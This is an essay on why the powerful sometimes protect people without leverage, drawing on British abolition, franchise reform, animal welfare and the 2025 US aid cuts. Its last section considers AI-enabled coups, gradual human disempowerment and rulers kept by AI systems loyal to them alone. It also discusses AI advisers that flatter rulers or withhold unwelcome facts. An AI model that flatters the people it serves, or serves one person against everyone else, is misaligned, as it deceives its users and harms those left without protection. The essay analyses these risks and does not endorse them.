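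Britain's naval patrols reduced the slave trade only modestly, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), although they took up more than 14% of the fleet at their peak and freed some 150,000 people. Slavers could often escape by flying another country's flag. The trade fell sharply after Brazil, the largest remaining buyer, acted against it in 1850. Kaufmann and Pape give Britain most of the credit because its warships had just entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships there.

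In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. His argument persuaded many historians until the 1970s, when Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* that slavery had been at its height when Britain gave it up. Drescher argued that public pressure forced the government to act against the country's economic interests. After a decade of debate, a reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* concluded that Drescher had undercut a vital part of Williams's thesis.

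French and American critics suspected that Britain was using the patrols to control the seas. But Britain's new bases in West Africa were far from the important trade routes, and its searches of foreign ships damaged relations with France and caused a war scare with the United States.

### From disapproval to action

Most Britons thought slavery was wrong by the middle of the eighteenth century, but did nothing about it for decades. In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown attributes the change to the American Revolution. The British mocked colonists who demanded liberty while owning slaves, and the colonists replied that British merchants ran the slave ships. Each side wanted to shame the other, but the argument made slavery a test of national character. After losing the war, Britain could use abolition to recover its moral standing.

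In an interview about the book, *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says that nearly every abolitionist had some other purpose that mattered at least as much. He doesn't think this made them insincere. The Quakers, who started the movement, had owned slaves. They gave up slaveholding mainly to stay true to their idea of what a Quaker should be, a motive close to a pure wish to see oneself as good. Thomas Clarkson, the movement's leading campaigner, also wanted to make a name for himself. Brown adds that the abolitionists rarely asked enslaved people what they wanted.

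Kaufmann and Pape find a similar concern with the self among the Protestant Dissenters, the churches outside the Church of England that supplied most of the movement's members. Dissenters saw slavery as part of a corruption that also affected the aristocracy and the established Church, and they wanted to redeem England. Many also believed that God would punish the whole nation for slavery. Someone who frees slaves to escape God's anger acts partly from fear of God, not of the slaves. This motive can protect people with no leverage, but only while their masters believe in such a God.

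The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *The Honor Code* (2010) gives honour a central role in Britain's campaign against slavery. His idea of honour includes both being entitled to respect and respecting oneself, so it combines reputation with moral self-image. Politicians appealed to Britain's honour, and northern towns competed to send Parliament the largest petitions. Appiah was most interested in the workers who signed. In Five Books' *The best books on Honour*, he argues that they were learning to take pride in manual labour and could not accept that slavery treated it as shameful. He does not think they acted out of care for the slaves, whom they had never met.

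A historian of slavery who reviewed Appiah's book in The New York Review of Books thought Appiah had explained part of the change but relied too heavily on a single cause. The reviewer said Appiah had missed a revolution in religious feeling and a new sensitivity to suffering, and pointed out that nobody can test what moved the leading abolitionists.

The campaign passes two of the three tests for moral self-image. An African on a ship bound for Brazil had no leverage over Britain, and stopping the ship was costly. But the campaign was very public, so concern for reputation could explain much of it. The sugar boycott is better evidence of a private motive. Clarkson estimated in the early 1790s that some 300,000 people had given up West Indian sugar, and few people other than their families and guests could have known.

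### Petitions, revolts and payments

Only about thirty members of the House of Commons were firmly committed to abolition before 1807. The movement made up for this with petitions. It sent Parliament 519 in 1791–92, with about 390,000 signatures, and more than 5,000 in 1833, with nearly 1.5 million. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the ruling politicians gave way because abolition was popular and threatened them less than other reforms, such as extending the vote. After 1832 Dissenters made up about a fifth of the electorate and could decide which party governed.

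Voters were using their votes on behalf of the slaves, who had none, so many politicians who voted for abolition may have been protecting their seats. That motive doesn't explain why the petitioners supported abolition, since they gained little from it and paid more for sugar as a result.

The British would pay only so much to oppose slavery. In 1841 abolitionists helped bring down a government that wanted to let in cheap slave-grown sugar, but in 1846 another government began to let it in. Brazil and Cuba then produced much more sugar, and traders shipped many more Africans there.

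Enslaved people did have some leverage in the colonies. In the French colony that became Haiti, they had freed themselves in a revolution that began in 1791. In Jamaica, tens of thousands joined a revolt at the end of 1831, less than two years before Parliament voted to end slavery. Williams thought that by 1833 the choice was between emancipation from above and emancipation from below. The revolt also helped British abolitionists, because the planters' militias killed hundreds of Black people and burned Methodist and Baptist chapels, which outraged churchgoers in Britain.

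Fear of revolt probably hastened Britain's 1833 decision to abolish slavery, but it doesn't explain why Britain kept chasing foreign slave ships for another thirty years, since a revolt in Cuba or Brazil would not have threatened British rule.

The £20 million went to the slave-owners. The people they had enslaved received nothing, and most had to keep working for them as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838. Most abolitionists objected, but Parliament was full of landowners who didn't want to weaken property rights. The payment made emancipation acceptable to the people with the most power to block it. It also means that the owners, including those who called themselves fathers to their slaves, showed less restraint than the taxpayers who compensated them.

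### When fear looks like principle

Britain's rulers gave up power in the same period by extending the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) attribute this to fear of revolution, though reformers often described it as justice.

In their model, a rich minority rules a poor majority. In most years the poor are too disorganised to revolt, and the rich give them nothing. Occasionally a war or a slump makes revolution possible, and the rich have to offer something to prevent it. They can share some of their income that year and promise to do the same in future, but the poor know the payments will stop once the danger has passed. The rich can instead give the poor the vote, which lets the poor set taxes in every later year.

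A simplified example shows why the promise can fail. Suppose that sharing is worth £10 a year to a poor family, and that the family values each year's money at 90% of the previous year's. Let *q* be the chance that revolution is possible in any future year. The rich will share only in those years, so the two offers are worth

promise = 10 + 90*q*

vote = 100

Suppose a revolution would be worth £50 to the family. If the danger returns in one year out of ten, the promise is worth £19, so the poor will revolt unless they get the vote. If it returns in eight years out of ten, the promise is worth £82, so the rich can keep power by paying the poor. In the model, then, well-organised workers may get welfare payments while badly organised ones get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became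 a democracy.

Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1831 reform bill, told Parliament that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Ideas about equality had also circulated for decades without persuading Europe's rulers to share power. Acemoglu and Robinson make an exception for votes for British women, which they attribute mostly to changed values, since women posed no serious threat of revolution. But letting women vote took little from the rich, so it is weak evidence that principle can overcome a large economic interest.

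Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that many of the rich gained from extending the vote. When few people could vote, politicians won elections by giving jobs and favours to voters who might switch sides. The other voters paid for this and got little back. A larger electorate is too expensive to buy this way, so politicians have to offer things that benefit everybody, such as clean water. Cholera made sewers valuable even to the rich, because an epidemic that began in the slums could reach their streets. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, while spending on the poor fell after 1832. This fits Lizzeri and Persico's account better than the simpler explanation that the rich extended the vote to placate the poor.

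Testing the fear explanation is hard because nobody recorded how frightened the rulers were. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) used revolutions in other countries as a proxy for fear, since these would alarm a government whatever was happening at home. They found that, between 1820 and 1938, each additional revolutionary event in Europe went with 75% higher odds of voting reform in neighbouring countries. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* gives the example of 1848, when revolutions in France and Germany preceded reforms in Denmark, Belgium and the Netherlands. Hidden differences between countries might explain some of this pattern, because those about to reform anyway might also have been more exposed to revolutions abroad. Aidt and Jensen calculate that such differences would have to matter at least 2.5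 times as much as the ones they measured to explain the whole result.

In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) found similar evidence within England. They counted the Captain Swing riots within ten kilometres of each constituency and found that nearby riots increased support for reform candidates in the 1831 election.

On either account, rulers shared power for reasons that had little to do with conscience, though they could have defended it with a speech about justice. The Reform Act of 1832 also gave many Dissenters the vote, and the Parliament they helped elect abolished slavery the next year. If fear of English labourers helped to pass the Act, it may also have helped to free slaves in Jamaica.

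### Animals

Farm animals are the closest real equivalent to Hume's powerless creatures. They cannot strike, vote or revolt, and nearly everyone wants to think of themselves as kind to animals.

The wish to see oneself as good has had some effect. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle, horses and sheep in 1822, when its colonies still had slaves. Every American state now treats some cruelty to animals as a serious crime. Americans spent about $152 billion on their pets in 2024, according to the American Pet Products Association.

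People also kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens. The Sentience Institute, a research group that favours giving more moral weight to animals, estimates that 99% of American farm animals live on factory farms. Most state cruelty laws exempt customary farming practices, so keeping a hen where she can't spread her wings may be legal if enough farmers do it. The federal law on humane slaughter doesn't cover chickens.

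Brown thinks eating meat is the best modern comparison with slavery before abolition. In his view, most people know that eating meat involves needless cruelty, but they don't see the cruelty and everyone around them eats meat. Many people would deny that eating meat is wrong, and they may be sincere. But psychologists have found signs that meat eaters adjust their view of animals to suit what they eat.

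Steve Loughnan and colleagues (2010) gave people dried beef or nuts to eat, then asked them about animals. Those who had eaten beef felt moral concern for fewer kinds of animal and gave a cow lower moral status. In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Brock Bastian and colleagues found that meat eaters credited a cow or a sheep with less of a mind when they read that it would be killed for food. In another experiment, people lowered their rating of an animal's mind when they expected to eat beef or lamb soon, but not when they expected to eat apples. Those who lowered it more felt less bad about eating meat.

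These were small studies of what people said, and none showed that anyone would have refused the meat without the excuse. An experiment by Boyka Bratanova and colleagues (2011) also suggests that self-interest isn't the whole explanation. Participants read about a tree kangaroo from Papua New Guinea, and thought it less able to suffer if they were told that the locals ate it. They weren't going to eat one and so needed no excuse, which means that calling an animal food may be enough to make people care less about it.

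People sometimes accept higher prices to protect farm animals. The European Union banned the barest cages for hens from 2012. About 63% of Californian voters supported a 2018 measure that required more space for hens, pigs and calves. A similar share had backed a measure in 2008, although few shoppers bought cage-free eggs at the time. Voters may reason that a law changes the whole industry, while buying one box of cage-free eggs changes nothing. They also face a direct question about cages, as the opera house's customers did when they had to tick "No, thank you". Shoppers can pick up the cheaper box without thinking about hens.

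### The 2025 cuts to American aid

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Donald Trump froze most American foreign aid. By March the government had cancelled about 83% of the programmes of USAID, the main aid agency, and it closed the agency in July. Many of the people affected depended on the United States for HIV drugs, malaria treatment or emergency food. Like the patients of the clinics that Buffett's money had supported, they had no vote on the decision.

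Officials defended the cuts with reasons that a decent person could accept. Trump's order said the aid industry often worked against American values. Others said much of the money went to waste or to political causes, poor countries should pay for their own clinics, and a government should put its own citizens first. Some of this was reasonable, since there was waste and some governments had come to rely on foreign money for basic health care. But these reasons didn't justify stopping medicine with almost no notice. When critics said people were dying, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress in May that nobody had died because of the cuts.

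Researchers disagreed. Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) projected in *The Lancet* that the USAID cuts could cause about 14 million extra deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. They based this on how death rates had differed between countries that received more and less USAID money, and assumed that the cuts would last. The true figure could be much lower if other donors or local governments replaced some of the money. Brooke Nichols of Boston University used a model to estimate that the cuts had caused about 600,000 deaths by November 2025.

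These are estimates, and far fewer deaths have been directly traced to the cuts. In April 2025 Save the Children reported that five children and three adults with cholera had died in South Sudan while walking for hours to find treatment, after the cuts closed clinics near their homes. Most such deaths are hard to trace, because a child who dies of malaria might have died anyway. Whatever its reasons, the government made the consequences easier to overlook when it also stopped funding the Demographic and Health Surveys, which had recorded child deaths in about 90 countries.

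The government did restore some of the aid:

- Courts ordered it to pay nearly $2 billion for work that aid groups and companies had already done.
- It reinstated contracts with two American factories that make peanut paste for starving children, within days of press reports about the cancellations.
- In April it restored emergency food programmes in several countries, including Somalia and Syria, after the United Nations warned that cutting them could be a death sentence for millions of people. It did not restore those in Afghanistan and Yemen.
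- In July Republican senators removed a $400 million cut to PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, from a bill that cancelled other aid.
- In early 2026 Congress approved about $9.4 billion for global health, more than twice what Trump had requested.

Contractors could sue, and the factories had American workers and members of Congress to speak for them. But HIV patients in Zambia had no leverage, and senators had little to gain from them. PEPFAR began under a Republican president, George W. Bush, with strong support from evangelical Christians, and it has saved an estimated 25 million lives. Some senators probably saw the program as proof that their party and country were good, which gave them a reason to defend it.

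Foreign aid took only about 1% of the federal budget, so its cost doesn't explain the cuts well. In a 2025 poll by the health research group KFF, Americans guessed on average that it took 26%. The share who thought the country spent too much on aid fell from 58% to 34% after they heard the true figure. Many people seem to have supported cuts because they thought aid cost much more than it did.

### When conscience has worked

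In all the successful cases, people with some power spoke up for people with none. Dissenters used their votes against slavery, British chapel-goers helped Khama and the other rulers from Bechuanaland, and senators defended PEPFAR. The people who spoke up were also organised. Many people disliked slavery before 1787, but politicians could ignore them until they had committees, petitions and candidates.

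Protection was more likely when the wrong was easy to see and clearly somebody's fault. Abolitionists printed a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold, and it horrified almost everyone who saw it. When a patient dies at home after a clinic closes, there is no such picture, and people can blame the disease or the local government. Film from inside a chicken shed can be shocking too, but shoppers rarely have to see it.

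The cost was also bearable, if only because it was spread over the whole population. At 1.8% of national income, few families would have noticed it as a separate loss. The people who stood to lose most from emancipation received compensation. Britons grew less willing to help when the price of sugar became a political issue. Rich donors also give up little that they need.

Britain's rivalry with France also came to favor abolition. In the 1790s revolutionary France abolished slavery, which made British abolitionists look like dangerous radicals. After Napoleon restored it in 1802, abolition became a way for Britain to show that it was morally superior to its enemy. A rival can make a country ashamed of what it would otherwise excuse, but only if both sides care about the same standard.

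These conditions come from a handful of cases whose outcomes we already know, so they are better treated as a hypothesis than as a rule. Kaufmann and Pape found only one clear example of a country sacrificing so much for a moral cause abroad, and they think it happened because the campaigners believed their own society was corrupt and needed reform. If they are right, people who are satisfied with their own goodness may be less willing to make such sacrifices than people who doubt it.

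## Would the wish to be good survive if AI removed the need for other people?

In every case so far, the powerful stopped needing some people but still needed others. The Sutherlands could do without their tenants, but they needed shepherds, and courts to order the evictions. Britain needed nothing from the Africans on Brazilian slave ships, but its politicians needed the votes of people who cared about them. Labour-replacing AI, meaning AI that does nearly all paid human work better or more cheaply than people, could end the need for shepherds and voters too, and there might then be nobody with leverage to speak up for people without it.

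### What the powerful still need from others

Workers with rare skills get good treatment because they can leave. The online book *The Intelligence Curse* cites Silicon Valley companies that offer programmers free meals and do their laundry. The laundry earns the company nothing, but it may stop a programmer from joining a competitor. The book explains schools, roads and fair courts similarly. A government funded by taxes collects more when its citizens are productive, so it has a reason to invest in them. If its revenue came from AI instead, that reason would disappear.

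*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to soldiers and officials. A government can't do too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers come from, because the soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Individual soldiers and officials can also refuse orders.

Even a dictator has to keep enough soldiers, civil servants and workers on his side, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. AI systems could replace these people and be loyal to the dictator alone. If he took power with human help, he could later replace his helpers too.

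| What the powerful need | What this gives other people | How AI could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Wages, and the power to strike or leave | AI and robots do the work |
| Taxes | Public services that make taxpayers more productive | The state taxes AI companies instead |
| Soldiers and police | The chance to refuse orders or change sides | Autonomous weapons and AI surveillance |
| Officials | The chance to delay, object or leak | AI systems run the administration |
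| Expertise | High pay, and a hearing for unwelcome advice | AI advisers, engineers and scientists |
| Approval | Votes, respect and the power to shame | AI propaganda, and AI companions that admire their owner |

By December 2026 the leading AI companies had gone a long way towards replacing expert work but still relied on people. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

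Governments are much further from being able to do without people. No country has replaced its army or civil service, and taxes on company profits made up only 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. *The Intelligence Curse* compares that with Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75% of its revenue from oil, and suggests watching whether other countries' revenues become similar. Robots are also still expensive. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production might bring below $1.

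AI may never completely remove the need for other people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, points out that these scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. People who are losing their jobs but can still vote have a strong reason to interrupt that progress.

People might also keep some leverage after losing their jobs. The essay *The benevolence of the butcher* takes its title from Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. It imagines that 10,000 people own all the AI and robots and live very well by trading with each other. Everyone else could still strike or riot, but the owners wouldn't need their work, and the robots would shoot when told to.

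A reader replied that citizens of a democracy wouldn't have to rely on the owners' kindness, because voters control the state, which takes taxes by force. The reader doubted that American democracy survives mainly because workers earn about 60% of the national income. Owners, like voters, have only a legal right and the expectation that the police will enforce it. The author answered that institutions might last for a while out of habit, until the people in charge noticed they could safely ignore them. The wish to be good matters most if the author is right.

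### When kindness costs almost nothing

The simplest reason to expect kindness is that it could become very cheap. Giving all 8.3 billion people $10,000 a year would cost $83 trillion, or 72% of the roughly $115 trillion the world now produces annually. If AI made the economy 100 times larger, the same payments would take 0.7%.

| World output | Cost of $10,000 a year for everyone | What 1% of output would give each person |
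|---|---|---|
| As today | 72% | $139 |
| 10 times larger | 7.2% | $1,390 |
| 100 times larger | 0.7% | $13,900 |

Even if most of the owners were entirely selfish, the others could still give enough. If all the owners had equal incomes, it would be enough for one in twenty to give away 15% of their income.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts this part of the argument, although he thinks humans would be unlikely to stay in control of such an economy. He argues that people who owned nothing and whose work had no value would live on charity from the state or private donors, but that this would cost little compared with total wealth. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, also thinks a tiny amount of redistribution and some private charity might let poor people live extremely well.

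Rich countries already support many people who will never work again, such as pensioners and severely disabled people. Almost nobody proposes to let them starve because they no longer produce anything. But this support isn't purely kindness, since pensioners vote, most of them have relatives who work, and younger people expect to be old one day.

The calculation also depends on what $10,000 would buy. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI companies could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Clothes and medicines might cost almost nothing while food became unaffordable because farmland was worth more as a site for data centres. The payments would therefore have to rise with the price of what people need to survive.

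So far, those who could give at little cost to themselves haven't always done so. Most of the richest Americans have given away much less than they could easily spare, and the United States cut foreign aid that cost it little. Mowshowitz thinks public support for a generous welfare state is falling, and only hopes that people would feel differently if they had plenty themselves.

In a large enough economy, even the present level of giving could provide everyone with a substantial income. The 400 richest Americans have given away 4.6% of their wealth so far. If the owners of an economy a hundred times the size of today's gave away that share of its output every year, and divided it equally, each person would receive about $64,000 a year. But rich donors have tended to give to universities and museums rather than to the very poor.

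Great wealth would also make other desires easier to satisfy. An owner who enjoyed humiliating people could afford to do it on a large scale, and the people under his control would gain nothing from a kinder owner elsewhere unless they could leave.

### Would a secure ruler become a better person?

Some writers on AI safety go further and argue that absolute power would improve most rulers if it were completely secure. They accept that powerful people have often behaved terribly, but blame the conditions those people ruled under. A king who lost his throne might die under torture along with his children, so he had reason to crush anybody who looked like a threat. Competition with other kings made him squeeze his subjects for money and soldiers.

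His advisers also had reasons to mislead him. In 1959 the Communist Party chief of Russia's Ryazan region promised the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he would triple its meat deliveries. The chief met the target partly by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock, which badly damaged the region's farming.

Some people think the wish to be good would survive, because most people wish others more good than harm and would act on that wish once nothing pushed them the other way. A ruler with unbeatable AI would have no rivals to fear, and he wouldn't need the forced labour that Leopold used to get rich in the Congo. His AI adviser would be better informed than any minister and would have no career to protect. He could also spend centuries listening to criticism and changing his mind. People who hold this view admit that a sadist might take power, with horrible results, and put the chance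 at between 1% and 10%. That range is a guess, since nobody has held power of this kind.

Some of the experiments on power fit their argument. Handgraaf's proposers and the Dutch millionaires seem to have become kinder when they no longer had to bargain. But the leaders in Bendahan's experiment took more for themselves as their power grew, even though they had no rivals to worry about.

The Sutherlands are a difficult case for the optimists. They were rich and had little to fear from their tenants, but they moved the tenants off the land anyway because they had a theory about what the land was for and how the people on it should live. A ruler with AI might have such a theory too. He might convert everybody to his religion, or abolish ways of life he considered backward, and believe he was helping, as did the Protectors who took Aboriginal children from their families in Australia.

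Critics also note that the same ruler can treat different subjects differently. Leopold ruled far more mildly in Belgium, where a parliament limited him, than in the Congo. The optimists can reply that Leopold wanted rubber from the Congo, while a ruler with AI would want nothing from anybody. But such a ruler might still want the land and energy that people were using. For example, the families in Australia's deserts were fairly safe until Britain needed land for testing its bombs.

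Comfort might also keep a ruler from changing much. People often rethink how they live because something has gone wrong, and a ruler who gets whatever he asks for may never have that reason. His adviser could explain his mistakes, but he would have to want to hear about them.

### How generosity could fail

The optimists' argument works best for a single ruler, because several rulers would still have to fear each other. Some optimists conclude that the most powerful AI would be safer if fewer people controlled it, especially as they also worry about what millions of people could do with it. Their critics find this alarming and would rather spread the power widely.

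If several states or companies did compete, each would have a reason to spend less on people who added nothing to its strength. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests that a state that taxed its AI companies to pay everybody an income could fall behind states that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that decision-makers who resist the pressure to replace people will lose out to those who give in.

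How much generosity would slow a country's growth depends on what the country promised. If two rivals were identical except that one gave away 0.7% of its output every year while the other reinvested everything, the generous one's economy would be about half the size of the other's after a century. But if it kept the payments at $10,000 a person, they would soon become too small a share of its growing economy to matter. Competition therefore gives more reason to expect people to lose their share of the wealth than to expect them to starve.

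Rivalry might even help. Alexander imagines plutocrats who each rule a planet and compete for subjects by offering them better lives. This would work only if the plutocrats wanted subjects and the subjects were free to leave.

Whoever ended up in control would probably not be a typical person. Forethought thinks heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to use AI to stage a coup. Anyone willing to send robots against their own government has already put aside many scruples. Optimists answer that people often gain power because others trust them, and that a decent person might seize control to stop somebody worse. This could be true, but an ambitious person has an obvious reason to believe it.

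Beliefs about what the powerful owe others also tend to change when it suits the powerful. Highland landlords opposed emigration while they needed their tenants, and called it a kindness once they didn't. The owners of AI might begin by thinking everybody deserves a comfortable life, and their own prosperity would give them little reason to doubt it. But over the decades some would ask why they were supporting billions of people who did nothing for them. They could call people who live on an allowance idle, and ungrateful if they complained.

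An allowance could shrink without anyone deciding to abolish it. If the owners cut it by 2% a year, $10,000 would fall to about $3,600 after fifty years and $1,300 after a century. No single cut would look cruel, and the owners could find an excuse for each one, such as an energy shortage or a more urgent project. Many people in the die-rolling experiments seem to have told only small lies, and an owner might likewise take from the poor in amounts too small to trouble his conscience.

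As living got harder, people might have fewer children, and the owners could regard that as the people's own choice. This is speculation, but it wouldn't require a wicked ruler or a sudden change of heart.

### What oil states suggest

Some countries, which political scientists call rentier states, already get much of their income from natural resources such as oil, without much help from their citizens. If governments treat people well only because they need them, we would expect these states to neglect their populations, and several do.

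*The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both desperately poor in the 1970s, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people stayed very poor while the president's circle kept the oil money.

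Sultan Qaboos of Oman may have been a better man than President Obiang of Equatorial Guinea. If so, the comparison suggests that a ruler's character matters a great deal once he no longer needs his people's taxes. But Eibl and Hertog's explanation is fear. They expect oil-rich rulers to keep the money for themselves unless somebody threatens their hold on power, and Qaboos took over in 1970 during a communist-backed rebellion. On this account, the rebellion was part of the reason more Omani children survived. A ruler whose AI could defeat any rebellion would not have that reason to build clinics.

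In small Gulf monarchies such as Qatar, foreigners do most of the work, while the state supports its own citizens generously even though it could manage without much of their labour. The foreign workers, whom it does need, have far fewer rights, so usefulness evidently doesn't decide who receives help in these countries. But the citizens are few, they share a religion and often family ties with their rulers, and the ruling families want their loyalty.

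Norway is the most encouraging example. It put its oil money into a fund now worth more than $300,000 for each citizen, and it remained a democracy. An optimist could reasonably expect other rich democracies to do the same with money from AI. *The Intelligence Curse* also reports a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

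However, Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. Oil provides only about 30% of the state's revenue, so the government still needs taxpayers, and it needs Norwegians to serve as police and soldiers. Its institutions have survived the oil windfall, but only while the government depended on people who could refuse to cooperate.

Even the rulers of the worst oil states need some people. Kulveit and colleagues note that these rulers use oil money to keep important groups, such as the army, loyal. This protects few ordinary people, but it forces the ruler to share with somebody. A ruler with an AI army could stop sharing even with those groups.

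### Does self-image need an audience?

A ruler who didn't need other people's labour might still want their respect. How long his wish to be good would last depends partly on whether a person can keep thinking well of himself without other people, and psychologists disagree about that.

Mark Leary compares self-esteem to a fuel gauge. According to his sociometer theory, self-esteem measures how much other people accept us, and a drop warns us to repair our relationships before they shut us out. In experiments that Leary and colleagues published in 1995, people who thought a group had chosen to leave them out felt worse about themselves than people who thought they had been left out by chance. In later experiments, disapproval lowered self-esteem even in people who had insisted that they didn't care what others thought.

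Self-esteem is broader than moral self-image, since a person can feel like a failure without feeling wicked. But if moral self-image works in a similar way, a ruler's conscience would come to depend on whoever was still around him, perhaps other owners, courtiers and AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companions to take over many of the roles of colleagues, advisers and romantic partners. A companion designed to please its owner could keep him thinking well of himself however he treated everybody else.

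Adam Smith distinguished the desire for praise from the desire to deserve it. A ruler who wanted only praise would be content with admiration from a machine or from subjects swayed by propaganda, while one who wanted to deserve praise would know that such admiration was worthless. Smith thought few people could do without praise, so he might not have expected many rulers of the second kind.

Other psychologists think people adopt the standards of their parents and teachers until these feel like their own, and then keep to them without reward. Karl Aquino and Americus Reed (2002) measured how much being kind and honest mattered to people, and separately how much they tried to show these traits in public. The first measure better predicted who gave food to a charity drive.

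Chuck Feeney's years of secret giving also suggest that some people's values can last without public praise. The sugar boycott, which hundreds of thousands of British people kept up at home, suggests the same. But Feeney had colleagues who knew what he was doing, and the boycotters had families and churches that shared their views. Nobody has yet tested whether such values would last for decades in people who didn't need anyone else.

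Bénabou and Tirole's model falls between the two theories. People in it judge themselves in private, but their conclusions depend on how others behave. A ruler like this could behave well without an audience, but he would still need to see other people behaving well. If he knew only a few dozen other owners and they had all stopped giving, he could stop too without thinking worse of himself.

These theories make different predictions for today's elites and for their successors. Nearly everyone who is powerful today grew up needing parents, teachers and friends who could be hurt or walk away. If values last once people have adopted them, these people might stay fairly decent after they stop needing anyone.

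The children of the powerful might grow up with AI nannies and servants that never took offence. They could still learn about kindness from stories and lessons, as children do now. But Levy and Peart read Smith as saying that only habit turns sympathy into a motive, and these children would get little practice.

But the successors might never take over. Mowshowitz expects a world with such advanced AI to have cured ageing, so the first generation of owners could stay in charge indefinitely. Everyone else would then depend on those owners keeping the values they started with, and even the most decent owner might change a great deal over several centuries.

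### Cheaper excuses

In the three-number model, a person behaves well only if c ≤ min(L, k), where c is what they give up by behaving well, L is what a good self-image is worth to them, and k is what they would have to give up to get an excuse. AI could lower all three. The table shows invented numbers for a ruler deciding whether to support people he doesn't need.

| Situation | c | L | k | What the ruler does |
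|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 6 | 10 | 4 | Finds an excuse |
| Kindness becomes 100 times cheaper | 0.06 | 10 | 4 | Supports them |
| He also cares much less about being good | 0.06 | 1 | 4 | Supports them |
| Excuses become 1,000 times cheaper | 0.06 | 10 | 0.004 | Finds an excuse |

In the third row, helping dependants costs so little that even a ruler with a weak conscience will do it, so his wish to be good could fade a long way before they suffered. The last row is more dangerous for them. If making excuses becomes easier than helping, he will abandon people he could help at almost no cost, even though he cares about being good as much as ever.

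AI could make it easier for rulers to excuse their actions. Rulers have always wanted help thinking well of themselves, and they used to get it from courtiers and friendly newspapers. An AI adviser could produce a persuasive defence of any policy in seconds and learn which arguments the ruler found most comforting. He could also tell it to manage the economy sensibly, and then never ask what happened to the people on the allowance. In Hamman's experiment, participants who handed the decision to an agent felt less responsible for the result, and a ruler could hand over far more to an AI that never reported feeling guilty.

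The ruler might also hear less criticism. During the Madras famine, the health officer William Cornish objected to the workers' ration and got it raised. If AI did the administration, there might be no official to object. Kulveit and colleagues think a state with advanced AI might be able to predict protests and stop them before they put pressure on the government. The ruler could then take the silence as proof that his subjects were content.

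An honest adviser, by contrast, would make it hard for a ruler to plead ignorance, because he could learn anything by asking. Optimists add that a very capable AI would flatter him only if he ordered it to, and that he would remember giving the order. Experiments give this some support, since Grossman found that people almost stopped avoiding information when they had to click to stay ignorant.

But a ruler could get a flattering adviser without asking for flattery. Rulers don't usually want subordinates who question them, and they may not want machines that do. A ruler might try two AI advisers, find the more critical one tiresome and keep the other. Companies that sell AI advisers would also have a reason to make them agreeable, because many customers like to hear that they are right.

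An honest AI adviser might still not protect people enough if it spoke only when asked. The ruler could choose not to ask, just as many dictators in Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment chose not to click a free button that would have shown how their choice affected the other player. The AI would protect people better if it told the ruler what he was doing to them whether or not he wanted to know.

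### Survival, fair shares and freedom

The argument that kindness would cost the powerful little is strongest when kindness means keeping people alive. People also want a fair share of the wealth and some control over their lives, and economic growth wouldn't make either easier for the powerful to give.

| What people would get | What the powerful would give up | Would growth make this cheaper? |
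|---|---|---|
| Enough to live on | A small part of their output | Yes, unless land and energy became too scarce |
| A fair share | Most of what they own | No |
| Freedom | Control over what others say and decide | No |

If the 10,000 owners in *The benevolence of the butcher* divided everything equally among 8.3 billion people, they would together keep about one part in 830,000, however rich the world became. Few people have ever given up so much to think well of themselves, and an owner who had lifted everyone out of poverty would probably feel he had done enough.

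People disagree about how much this would matter. Mowshowitz would happily let others own galaxies if the political system was stable and he and his family could live in comfort without ageing. But he takes seriously the objection that great wealth soon turns into political power. Alexander quotes a forecast of a future like a much richer and more static Norway, where everybody lives well but people without capital can hardly affect anything beyond their own circle.

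Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, in which people can't meet even their basic needs. They think relative disempowerment could look like great prosperity. They compare it with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who produce more elaborate art and have closer ties with one another than before, but have little influence over the states they live in.

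Freedom may be the hardest of the three for a ruler to grant. If he lets people organise against him, he risks losing his position, and no amount of wealth would make up for that. He would also have a good excuse for refusing, since his subjects would be safe and well fed and his AI might really govern better than they could. The bishop's steward at Winchester didn't want his tenants to treat favours as rights, and a ruler who enjoyed being generous might feel the same way.

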